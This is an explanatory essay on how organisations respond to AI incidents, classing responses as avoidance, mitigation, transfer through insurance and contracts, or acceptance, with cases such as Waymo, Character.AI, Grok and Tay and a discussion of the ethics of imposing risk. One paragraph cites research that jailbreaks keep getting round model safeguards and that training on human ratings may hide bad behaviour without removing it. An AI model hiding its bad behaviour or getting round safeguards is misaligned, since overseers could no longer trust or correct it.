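Some withdrawals are limited in area and time. Under Californian rules described by Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials can declare a zone that driverless cars must leave and stay out of until the incident is over. The operator avoids the risk in that zone and continues to operate elsewhere.

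Bans for one group of users raise a different problem. Several families have sued Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, over harm to teenagers. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit their daily chat time until then, initially to two hours. They could still use the characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories, and adults could keep chatting.

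The two-hour limit was a mitigation, because it reduced teenagers' exposure while the chats continued. The ban was avoidance, at least for users whom the company recognised as minors. If many minors pass as adults and keep chatting, the ban has only made the activity rarer, which makes it a mitigation. The same applies to a national ban if people can easily disguise their location. Anyone recording such a ban should therefore note how the company decides who falls under it.

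The restrictions on Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, are harder to classify. Users had been asking Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. On 9 January 2026 its developer, xAI, limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. This was a mitigation, since the feature remained available to a smaller group. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account, even for paying subscribers, from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal.

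Under the rule suggested above, X's second step was mitigation, because X added a filter but still allowed the activity that gave rise to the harm, which was editing photographs of people. Undressing people in photographs was the harm itself. Somebody who regards changing a person's clothes in a picture as a separate feature could reasonably say that X removed that feature and call the step avoidance. A coder would do better to record exactly what X blocked, for whom and where, because that information remains useful even when people disagree about the class.

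A company can also withdraw a system and later launch a similar one under another name. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter in March 2016, within a day of launch, after users got it to post racist messages. In December it introduced Zo, another chatbot for casual conversation. The test for avoidance concerns the activity, and with Zo, Microsoft was again offering English speakers a chatbot to talk to. Someone who searched an incident database only for "Tay" would miss this and find a permanent withdrawal. Whether a successor resumes the old activity is partly a matter of judgement, but that conclusion is reasonable when the new system does much the same job for much the same people.

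### What people use instead

People who lose access to a system may still want what it provided, and whatever they use instead has its own risks. NIST advises organisations to consider viable non-AI alternatives when they manage AI risks, and to collect feedback on how changes in deployment, including decommissioning a model, could create harm.

A passenger who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway can instead take a slower Waymo through the city or travel by freeway with a human driver. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study of roughly 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At those rates, moving a million miles of travel from Waymos to human drivers would add about 2.8 crashes.

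The crash rates do not show that the freeway pause caused more harm than it prevented. They are averages, and Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so they may be a poor guide to freeway safety. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly. A record built up over many miles may therefore not apply to the cars now on the road.

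The people at risk are different too. The DMV acted to protect construction workers, who are safer without Waymos in their closed lanes however the passengers travel. Any extra crashes on the passengers' way home would instead hurt the passengers and other road users.

Teenagers barred from Character.AI could likewise turn to a companion app with weaker age checks, turn to a general chatbot, or stop using chatbots. Whoever writes an incident report can't be expected to work out the net effect of a withdrawal, but can note which alternatives people turned to, if anyone has reported them. The entry "avoid" then applies only to the system the company withdrew.

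### When the failure comes back

A mitigation aimed at one failure may not prevent it. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists the affected software as every version from the 20 August release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. Waymo said it had fully deployed the corrected software by mid-November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 cars.

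By then, Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passings of school buses since the start of the school year. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports the district's complaint that the passings continued after software updates, with five in November and another on 1 December. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating a further incident in Austin on 12 January 2026.

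In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it has received no school-bus citations since March, St-Pierre reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

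Neither side's figures settle whether the update made violations less likely. NHTSA relies on a count of incidents, which could rise because more cars were meeting more buses. Waymo relies on citations, but a car can pass a stopped bus without being cited. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run. To settle the question, one would need to compare the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the update.

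The same difficulty affects any growing service. If the retailer's filter halves the chatbot's error rate while conversations triple to 150,000, errors rise from 50 to 75. The retailer can truthfully announce that it has made errors less likely, even though more customers are misled. A record of a mitigation should therefore state whether the claimed improvement is per conversation, per mile or in total.

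Waymo's freeway problem also came back after a repair. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall of nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026. The cars' software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May. After freeway rides resumed, Rivers reports, eight incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none led to a collision or an injury. In the DMV's view, the cars had kept entering construction zones despite the earlier corrections.

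The two sets of incidents are related but different. In spring, cars drove past signs closing a ramp, while the November recall concerned cars that entered a closed lane and continued along it. Roadworks differ in their signs, cones and layout, so software that handles one arrangement may still fail at another. Conventional software can have this problem too, but a programmer can often trace the fault to particular lines of code. Much of an AI system's behaviour comes from training, so developers commonly repair it by training it on more examples or adding a check for the known failure. These fixes may not cover situations that nobody anticipated.

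Language models have similar limits. In their research review, Popchanovska and colleagues note that models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts written to get round their safeguards, even after the safeguards improve. Some researchers argue that training a model on human ratings of its answers may hide bad behaviour without removing it. Testers who simulate attacks find rare and serious weaknesses, but may miss broader classes of risk. Letting a model look up documents reduces invented answers, but the benefit depends on their quality, and the system becomes more complex. The review gives good reasons to expect some failures to recur, but no figure for how often they do.

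A repair can also introduce a new fault. The school-bus recall covered only software from the 20 August release onwards, which suggests that this release caused the problem or made it worse. If so, Waymo could in principle have returned to the previous version in September, but it would have lost any improvements made in the August release.

It is therefore safer to record a mitigation against a named failure than against an AI system's risk in general. The school-bus update, for example, was meant to stop cars from passing school buses and had no obvious relevance to construction zones. When a failure returns, the new report should also link to the earlier response. Without a link from the November incidents to the June recall, the June entry would still read as though Waymo had fixed the problem with construction zones.

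## Transfer: moving the cost of a risk and not the harm

Insurance and the other contracts that risk managers call "transfer" change who pays for a chatbot's mistakes, but they do not make the chatbot safer.

NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (SP 800-39, 2011) defines risk transfer as shifting all responsibility or liability for a risk to another organisation, and risk sharing as shifting part of it. It adds that transfer "reduces neither the likelihood of harmful events occurring nor the consequences", whether the harm falls on the organisation's own operations, on individuals or on the nation. An appendix refers more loosely to "a lessening of risk" through sharing and transfer. The two passages are compatible if the appendix means the organisation's own exposure. The main text is the better guide for a record of incidents, because such a record is about harm.

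Most so-called transfers are a form of sharing, because the company keeps part of the cost. NIST describes a shared risk in a footnote as one that each party accepts, so a complete record of a transfer would also show what the company kept.

Public bodies have fewer ways to transfer a risk. Legislation or policy generally sets their liability, and according to NIST they usually can't pass it on by buying insurance. If a welfare agency's system wrongly stops someone's benefits, the agency's response may not include any transfer.

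### Five ways to move a cost

Suppose all 50 of the retailer's misled customers claim their £200 in the same year, a total of £10,000. Liability insurance pays claims that other people bring against the policyholder. With an excess of £2,000, the retailer would pay the first £2,000 and the insurer the other £8,000, if the policy covers this kind of claim and its limit is high enough.

The retailer may also have an indemnity from the developer, which is a promise to cover the retailer's losses from specified events. A liability cap can greatly reduce the amount the developer has to pay. If the contract limits the developer's liability to £3,000 a year, the retailer or its insurer bears the remaining £7,000.

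Outsourcing moves the work of managing a risk, but it moves the cost only if the contract provides for that. In its guide, e-Governance Academy gives the example of a subcontractor that monitors an information system and stops attacks before they do too much damage. This is partly mitigation, since a competent subcontractor reduces the harm. In the same guide, the Academy warns that sharing a risk can create new ones, and that an organisation can share responsibility for managing a risk but not normally liability for its impact.

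That warning seems to contradict NIST, which says that transfer shifts liability. The apparent conflict comes from the difference between paying for a harm and being legally responsible for it. An insurer or developer can agree to pay the retailer's bill, but the customer can usually still claim against the retailer, which owes the money even if its insurer refuses to pay.

Terms of use have the opposite effect. If the retailer's terms make customers responsible for checking the chatbot's answers, and a court upholds those terms, the cost stays with the customers.

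| Mechanism | Where the cost goes | Who agreed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | From the policyholder to the insurer, within the policy's limits | Policyholder and insurer | The people harmed |
| Vendor indemnity | From the deployer to the developer | Deployer and developer | The deployer's customers |
| Outsourcing | To the contractor, if the contract provides for it | Deployer and contractor | The deployer's customers |
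| Liability cap | Anything above the cap stays with the other party to the contract | Both parties, though a small firm may have had little choice | Customers, and anyone else with a claim against the other party |
| Terms of use | To the user | The company, and the user by clicking | People who never used the system |

The user's agreement is often a formality. *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that consumers have little or no power to negotiate software contracts. Makers of physical products once relied on similar disclaimers. Courts threw those out in the mid-20th century, but the essay argues that software disclaimers largely survive.

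Bystanders have not agreed to any terms, even as a formality. In a blog post on advanced AI, the Institute for Law & AI argues that developers and their customers get most of the benefits, while third parties bear most of the risk and have no choice about it. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car has not accepted the passenger's terms of use, and a contract generally binds only the people who made it.

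Transferring the cost to an insurer makes it more likely that someone can pay an injured person's claim, while transferring it to a user through restrictive terms of use makes it less likely that the user has a claim at all. A response form that offers only "transfer" would combine the two, so it should also record who gave up the cost and who took it on.

### AI insurance in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most insurance for AI was unintentional. General liability, professional liability and cyber policies did not mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. The law firm Fenwick gives the examples of a cyber policy that pays for a data breach involving an AI system and a technology company's policy that covers software errors. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" with the "silent cyber" of about twenty years ago, when ordinary policies covered hacking losses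 that insurers had never priced.

Insurers have begun to exclude losses from AI. In 2025 W.R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and fiduciaries, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The exclusion applies to the use or development of AI, and even to a policyholder's failure to detect AI-generated content from someone else.

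In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office introduced three exclusions for commercial general liability policies. This American body, part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms on which most such policies are based. Its initials are also ISO, but it has no connection with the publisher of ISO 31000. Insurers can choose whether to use the forms:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel and some invasions of privacy.
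- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage, and is for the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines the term broadly, as any machine-learning system that can produce text, pictures, computer code or other content from what it learned in training. The definition does not distinguish a chatbot that drafts an email from an agent that sends it.

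The connection to AI can be remote. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a company that uses AI to investigate workplace accidents. If the AI's output contributes to a later injury, the insurer may deny the claim under CG 40 47. Some insurers' own wording is broader. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes one policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the actual or alleged use of generative AI. Under that wording, a claimant's allegation might be enough to exclude the claim. The firm says policyholders can negotiate such terms.

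The new forms would make little difference to the retailer's £200 errors. A customer who gets a wrong answer about refunds has lost money but not suffered injury or property damage, so a general liability policy would probably not have covered the claim anyway. The forms would matter if the chatbot told a customer to bypass the safety switch on a heater, because that could cause injury or property damage.

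It is unclear how many policies now contain an exclusion. Rosanes reports that by April 2026 five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use the standard forms or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026, but that count does not show how many policies carry the wording. In July, a man who helped write the standard forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

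Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that helps underwriters assess AI risk, similarly told Hinton (2026), in an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that an insurer can file an exclusion without applying it. She also said that many companies had lost protection they assumed they had, often without notice. Such a company has kept the cost of a risk without deciding to, so it has not retained the risk "by informed decision", as ISO 31000's definition requires.

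Some insurers explicitly cover AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of cover. One adds AI to an existing policy, such as a cyber policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses. The other is a separate policy for risks such as invented answers, data leaks, intellectual property infringement and reputational damage. Limits go up to $50 million, which is a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest deployments will need, and the policies are expensive and often narrow. The report's lead author works for a company that insures AI, and its co-authors include employees of insurers, brokers and AI developers, so many of them would benefit from a larger market.

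Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses caused by failures of the underlying model. Three developers supply more than 80 per cent of the models that businesses use, so one defect could lead to claims from many policyholders at once. The exclusion would leave a retailer that rents its model uninsured against one of its main risks. It would also be hard to apply, because without good technical logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the retailer's configuration caused an error.

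Even a mature insurance market may transfer only a small part of the cost. Trout and colleagues report that among businesses with cyber insurance, the policy covers 28 per cent of the losses from an average breach.

### Why incident reports rarely mention transfer

A company normally arranges a transfer before anything goes wrong, because insurers rarely cover a loss that has already happened. An incident report begins with the event, so its writer would have to look for the transfer in contracts that were already in force. Most of those contracts are private.

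*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that companies have little incentive to publicise their failures. Cyber insurers may even avoid collecting detailed information about an incident, because people suing their policyholder could obtain and use it.

Payment may come months or years later, after journalists have stopped covering the incident. Most researchers also don't look for it. According to Richards and colleagues, a response in the AI Incident Database should include at least a proactive and direct acknowledgement of the incident, but an insurer can pay a claim without any public acknowledgement. None of the ten actions that Xiao and colleagues counted is insurance or an indemnity.

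Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to disclose some events to investors, so their filings are a more promising place to look. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares such filings with 1,901 AI incidents. Under its coding instructions, a filing counts as a response if, for example, the company reports a financial charge, a recall or a settlement that recognisably relates to the incident. The search covers current filings up to 90 days after the incident's record date or its start, whichever is later. A charge in this period could show a cost that the company expected to bear itself, but the search would miss a later recovery from its insurer.

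A low count of transfers in incident data is therefore very weak evidence of how often companies transfer risk. Where a report doesn't mention insurance or indemnities, "unknown" is a more accurate entry than "none". Terms of use are an exception, because they are public and anyone with an archived copy can check whether a company changed them after an incident.

### Compensation

Incident reports sometimes mention money, usually a refund or a settlement. If the retailer refunds a customer's £200, the loss moves from the customer back to the company, whereas restrictive terms of use move losses to the customer. But a single refund does not transfer risk in either direction, because it does not determine who will pay for the next error.

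If the retailer instead promises to refund anyone the chatbot misleads from now on, its customers no longer bear the risk of future losses, so for them the promise is a transfer. For the retailer, the closest of the four classes is "accept", because it has knowingly taken on a cost it could have left with others.

An earlier transfer can also fund compensation. The customer may receive £200 from the retailer without knowing that an insurer or the developer supplied the money. A newspaper would report that the retailer paid, and a coder who took this literally would wrongly record the retailer as bearing the cost.

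In a settlement, the claimant normally gives up the right to sue again over the same incident. This limits the retailer's loss from that claim, but not from other customers' claims. Compensation is best recorded in its own field, with the amount, the payer and, if reported, the source of the money. A separate entry under "transfer" is justified only if the parties have also changed who pays for future harm.

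### Blaming the user or the supplier

Companies often say after an incident that somebody else was responsible. Tesla released vehicle logs to suggest that a driver was at fault, and the publisher of *Sports Illustrated* pointed to an outside supplier. These statements are not transfer, because they do not oblige the driver or the supplier to pay anything. NIST likewise advises that sharing or transferring a risk should focus on the success of the organisation's work, "not assigning blame".

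A coder can tell a transfer of cost from a statement of blame by imagining that the company had said nothing. If the supplier would still owe the company money, a contract or the law has moved the cost, and the statement only draws attention to that. If the supplier would owe nothing, the statement has not moved any cost and belongs with denials. A court may later agree that the driver was at fault, but then the court's judgment determines who pays, not the company's statement.

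A news report may not reveal whether a risk was transferred. In the publisher's case, the supplier's reported assurances about who wrote the articles could be part of a contract that entitles the publisher to compensation, or they could be a few lines in an email. Without the contract, a coder can record only that the publisher blamed its supplier and that whether any transfer took place is unknown.

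New terms of use are harder to classify. The retailer's notice telling customers to check the refund rules is a mitigation if it only advises them. If the retailer also makes the notice part of its terms and uses it to refuse refunds, it transfers a cost to the customers who didn't check, at least where the terms are enforceable. The same notice can be both a mitigation and a transfer, and the record should then have an entry for each.

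### Can insurers make AI systems safer?

Defenders of transfer can reply that it changes how companies behave. An insurer loses money when its policyholders cause harm, so it has a reason to demand precautions.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways insurers can reduce harm. They can leave part of each loss with the policyholder, charge more for greater risks, monitor behaviour, or refuse cover to companies that do not follow certain practices. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. But insurance creates moral hazard, because a company has less reason to be careful when someone else will pay. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than the loss of care causes.

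Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. For small risks and for accidents involving its own product, a company already faces market pressure as well as the threat of being sued. On this account, insuring the retailer's chatbot would do little to protect its customers. Insuring the most advanced AI developers against catastrophe could do more, but Trout thinks governments would have to require it and design the requirement carefully.

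Trout and colleagues describe an encouraging precedent from medicine. American anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers began pooling information from past claims after premiums rose in the 1970s. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15 to 25 per cent less for insurance. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other parts of medicine also improved in those decades, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the fall was due to the insurers.

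The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would identify the best security measures and reward companies for using them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers largely failed to do this. Insurers sent companies long questionnaires, but most insurers based their prices on a company's revenue and industry, so better security did not make insurance cheaper. Questionnaires can also miss poor implementation. For example, a company may truthfully report that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but forget to switch it on for some old accounts.

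Multi-factor authentication is also the main example on the other side. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks in the 2010s with helping to make it standard. Trout and colleagues agree that insurers eventually settled on such minimum controls, but think that acting sooner might have reduced the surge in ransomware that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. Both accounts are plausible. Insurers can spread a simple measure that is easy to ask about, even if their prices do little to reward good security in general.

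For AI, insurers would need to ask for different measures. Hinton reports that Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026, looking for a standard cybersecurity control that could have prevented or reduced the harm. Kenneally found none in 329 cases (92 per cent), and in the other 28 the controls would have helped only partly. A login check, for example, can establish who is using a chatbot but not whether its answer is correct. These are one person's judgements, and Kenneally's company has a commercial interest in new kinds of control, but it is hard to dispute that harms involving no break-in call for different measures.

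Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test AI systems directly, for example by measuring how often a model invents answers on the tasks it will perform, and charge less when the results are good. They think gains like those in anaesthesia are possible, but say they are not predicting them. If an insurer required the retailer to add a filter to its chatbot, the policy would still be a transfer and the filter would be a mitigation. A drop in errors would be evidence that the filter works, but it would count in favour of insurance only if the retailer would not have added the filter anyway.

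## Accept: who decides and who bears the remaining risk

A company has kept the risk if it keeps using an AI system unchanged and has nobody else to pay for the system's errors. Whether it has accepted the risk depends on what happened inside the company.

ISO describes this class as retaining a risk "by informed decision", which means that somebody knows about the risk and decides to keep it. The person deciding also needs authority, which is part of ISO's definition of a risk owner. NIST's framework makes an organisation's executives responsible for decisions about AI risks. The decision also needs a record. NIST's playbook advises organisations to document their procedures for accepting risks and to mark in their plans which risks they have accepted. A manager could accept a risk in an unrecorded conversation, but a year later it would be hard to distinguish that from having made no decision.

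The retailer's head of customer service might learn that the chatbot misleads 50 customers a year at a total cost of £10,000, and that a filter to halve the errors would cost £15,000. If she signs a note explaining why she won't buy the filter, she has met all three conditions. A call-centre worker who notices the errors and does nothing knows about the risk but has no authority to accept it. A board that approved "AI risks" in general, before anyone had measured the error rate, had authority and left a record, but did not know what it was accepting.

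A decision to accept a risk can also become outdated. Under ISO's vocabulary, accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. If the number of chatbot conversations triples, the expected harm rises to £30,000. The same filter would then prevent losses equal to its cost, and the signed note would no longer justify doing without it.

### What "no action" can mean

A newspaper reports that the retailer took no action after its chatbot misled a customer. That report could describe at least five different situations.

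| What happened at the retailer | Did management know of the risk? | Did someone with authority decide? | What the journalist sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complaint never reached management | No | No | No change |
| Engineers are still looking for the cause | In part | Not yet | No change |
| The press office declines to comment | Unknown | Unknown | No change |
| The retailer added a filter without announcing it | Yes | Yes, to mitigate | No change |
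| The head of customer service signed the note | Yes | Yes, to accept | No change |

Only the last row is acceptance, and the journalist can't tell it from the others. A report of no action is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone knew about the risk, made an authorised decision or recorded it. An empty response field is even weaker evidence, because perhaps nobody looked for a response. Only about 5 per cent of incidents in the AI Incident Database have a tagged response, so a coder who entered "accept" for the rest would record hundreds of decisions that may never have been made.

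Knowledge is the easiest of the conditions to establish from outside. A company that has answered a complaint knows about the problem, at least in outline. If it then continues unchanged for a year, it has kept the risk, but it may not have decided to, because the complaint may have spent the year in a queue. "Risk kept, decision unknown" describes this more accurately than "accepted".

Better evidence of a decision sometimes appears later. Internal documents may come out in a lawsuit, or a developer may publish a known limitation and explain why it released the system anyway. A coder can then change the entry and record the date of the decision, which may precede the incident.

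Organisations also often accept some risk alongside other treatments. A filter that halves the retailer's errors still leaves 25 misled customers and £5,000 of expected losses a year, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. Under NIST's framework, a system's remaining safety risk should not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance itself. The customers who will lose the £5,000 need not be involved in the decision.

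### The people who did not decide

The moral objection to treating "accept" as an ordinary risk treatment can be set out in four steps:

1. Accepting a risk is legitimate only if whoever decides would bear the harm, or if the people who would bear it consent.
2. Harm from AI systems often falls on people who neither decided to use the system nor consented to the risk.
3. In such cases, a company's decision to accept the risk does not make it legitimate.
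4. An incident report that says a company "accepted" a risk may therefore describe a risk that the company imposed on others.

The first premise reflects a distinction that probability calculations leave out. A customer has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £200 whether they chose to take the risk or never heard of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk argues that a reasonably complete ethics of risk must separate risks that people take voluntarily, risks that others impose on them with their acceptance, and risks that others impose without it.

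*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) makes a similar distinction, using the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A 16th-century sailor who crosses the Atlantic takes the risk of capture by pirates, because he decided to sail. Luhmann calls harm that comes from outside a person's own decisions a "danger". An organisation that uses an AI system to make decisions takes a risk, while the people it makes decisions about face a danger.

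*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, provides some evidence for the second premise. The experts rated how vulnerable seven groups were to various AI risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Vulnerability combined a group's exposure to AI systems with how badly it would suffer if the harm occurred. The experts judged users and "affected stakeholders", such as employees subject to an AI system's decisions, to be the most vulnerable. They judged companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data to be the least vulnerable.

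The survey recorded opinions about vulnerability rather than measuring harm, and it did not ask whether anyone had consented. Many users choose to use AI knowing that it makes mistakes, so the premise is most convincing for people who don't use it. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) discusses residents of Chandler, Arizona, who attacked the self-driving cars that Google was testing there in 2018. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother said, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

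Some philosophers think the test wronged the boy even though the car did not touch him. They disagree about why, and Maheshwari and Nyholm review four explanations. Aaron James appeals to people's interest in controlling their own exposure to danger. Rahul Kumar argues that the wrong is imposing more risk than others could reasonably agree to. John Oberdiek objects that someone who imposes a risk claims authority over another person's life and leaves that person fewer safe options. Maria Paola Ferretti also counts lost options, but as a loss of freedom.

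Maheshwari and Nyholm add a fifth explanation, domination. A slave with a kind master isn't free, because the master could stop being kind whenever he liked. On this view, residents are in a comparable position if a company can decide how much danger to expose them to and nothing obliges it to consider their safety.

On Kumar's account, a company that keeps its cars within reasonable limits does not wrong the residents. On the domination account, it may still wrong them if its restraint is purely voluntary, and an outside check on the company would matter more than a better safety record.

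In ISO's sense, the retailer accepts only the risk's effect on its own objectives and does not claim to accept anything for its customers, so someone could also object that the argument misunderstands the word "accept". That reading is fair for a company's own risk register, but an incident report is about the harm. A reader who sees "risk accepted" beside a description of misled customers will naturally take it to mean the risk to those customers.

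Even if companies can legitimately impose small risks on strangers without asking, calling such a risk "accepted" hides the fact that the company made the decision and the strangers bore the risk.

### Three roles

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in *Five Types of Risky Situation* (2010), classified situations by who decides, who benefits and who bears the cost. Three roles can be divided among one, two or three parties in five ways, and AI offers an example of each:

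| Who fills the roles | Example |
|---|---|
| One party decides, benefits and bears the cost | A programmer lets an AI agent work on her own files, which it may delete |
| One party decides; another benefits and bears the cost | A doctor uses an AI system to choose a patient's treatment |
| One party decides and bears the cost; another benefits | A volunteer rides in an experimental car so that later models will be safer |
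| One party decides and benefits; another bears the cost | A company tests driverless cars among pedestrians |
| Three different parties | A regulator permits driverless cars, passengers get the rides, and pedestrians face the danger |

"Accept" describes the programmer and the volunteer well, because they decide about harm to themselves. In the doctor's case the patient can consent, so a report should state whether the patient did. In the last two cases, the pedestrians usually haven't agreed to the risk.

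In real cases these roles overlap, since pedestrians also ride in taxis. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, deals with this by classifying people instead of situations. The analyst first identifies who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decision. One person can have several of these roles, which gives seven possible combinations. The analyst then looks for ethically problematic combinations, and finally weighs individual risks and benefits, their distribution, and people's rights and power.

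*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which applies the method to a technique for speeding up blockchains, singles out two combinations. In one, people decide and benefit without sharing the exposure, so they have a reason to take too much risk. In the opposite case, people face the risk without benefiting or having a say.

The retailer's managers are in the first of these positions. Its customers are exposed to the risk and don't decide, but they are somewhat better off than the people at the other extreme because the chatbot gives most of them quick and correct answers. A pedestrian who never uses driverless taxis may get nothing from them, except for some added safety if the taxis crash less often than human drivers.

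Hansson and Hélène Hermansson had earlier proposed seven questions about the relations between the three roles. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, list them:

- How far do the people exposed to the risk benefit from it?
- Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?
- Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
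- How far do the people who run the risk decide on it?
- Do they have all the relevant information?
- Are there people whom nobody can inform or include in the decision?
- Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?

Some of the answers may change after an incident. Before the first complaint, neither the retailer nor its customers knew how often the chatbot was wrong. If the retailer then counts the errors and says nothing, only the customers lack that information. One might therefore reasonably excuse the original exposure but criticise the decision to continue it. Judging fairness requires a moral theory, so it is a poor task for a coder, but a coder may well find the answers to the questions about information and benefit in a news report.

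### Can anyone consent for the public?

Taken literally, the first premise would rule out ordinary activities such as driving. Anyone who drives through a town slightly increases the danger to everyone in it, and can't ask them all for permission. If every resident had to agree, each would have a veto, and the result would be "a society of stalemates", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

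Hansson, who also wrote that entry, proposes a weaker principle. Everyone has a right not to face risks from other people's actions, but other considerations can sometimes override that right. Drivers endanger one another and each gains from being allowed to drive, so the exchange is roughly fair. Modern societies need to extend this principle of exchange to different kinds of risk and benefit. Exposing someone to a risk can then be acceptable as part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage".

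On this view, a law or a regulator's approval can largely substitute for consent. California's DMV permits driverless cars under published conditions and can restrict where they operate, as it did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Voters have some influence over the legislature that gave the DMV those powers. When a regulator has examined a particular risk and set a limit, a company that stays within it has a much better claim to legitimacy than one that decided alone how much risk was acceptable.

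The reply is much weaker when nobody has made a rule. A legislature that has not yet considered chatbots has not consented to their errors on the public's behalf. Permission may also rest on outdated information. If a regulator approved a system assuming it would fail once in a million uses, that approval doesn't obviously still apply if the system turns out to fail once in a thousand. A rule can also benefit most people while leaving the same minority to bear the harm, and such an arrangement may not be equitable in Hansson's sense.

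Consultation is another possible answer. ISO 31000 has a clause on communication and consultation, and it tells organisations choosing a treatment to consider the views of stakeholders, including outsiders, as well as costs. A company that follows this advice in good faith will probably learn about harms it would otherwise have missed.

The company still makes the decision. Residents could tell Google that they did not want to take part in its test, and Google could record this and continue. ISO 31000 is a set of voluntary guidelines, so it would give the residents no right to a hearing. NIST's framework provides for consulting affected communities about assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation decides when to consult them. Records of a consultation are useful evidence that a company knew about a risk and considered it, but they don't show that the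 people it consulted agreed.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an AI system causes $10 million of harm a year to people outside the firm that runs it. The firm pays for 10 per cent of this, or $1 million, through claims and refunds. A control that would halve the harm costs $2 million a year.

| Per year | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | $10m | $5m |
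| Part of the harm the firm pays for | $1m | $0.5m |
| Part left with the people harmed | $9m | $4.5m |
| Cost of the control | $0 | $2m |
| Total cost to the firm | $1m | $2.5m |
| Total cost to everyone | $10m | $7m |

The control costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of harm, so society gains $3 million. The firm spends the $2 million but saves only $0.5 million in payments, so it loses $1.5 million. A careful, honest manager who knows all the figures, has the authority to decide and records the reasons will therefore reject the control and accept the risk, and will have met every condition of acceptance.

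A firm that looks only at its own costs buys a control when its share of the prevented harm exceeds the price. Here the control costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of harm, so the firm would buy it only if it had to pay for more than 40 per cent of that harm. If its share were 10 per cent, it would spend at most $0.5 million. It would then reject every control that halves the harm and costs between $0.5 million and $5 million, even though each would benefit society.

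An insurer might take over the firm's $1 million of claims for a premium of $1.1 million. If the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, the control now saves the firm nothing and costs it $2 million. If the insurer halves the premium to reflect the lower claims, the control saves $0.55 million, which still leaves the firm $1.45 million worse off. In both cases the firm is better off without the control, and the system continues to cause $10 million of harm. Even an insurer that sets its prices perfectly has no financial reason to reduce the $9 million of harm that nobody claims for.

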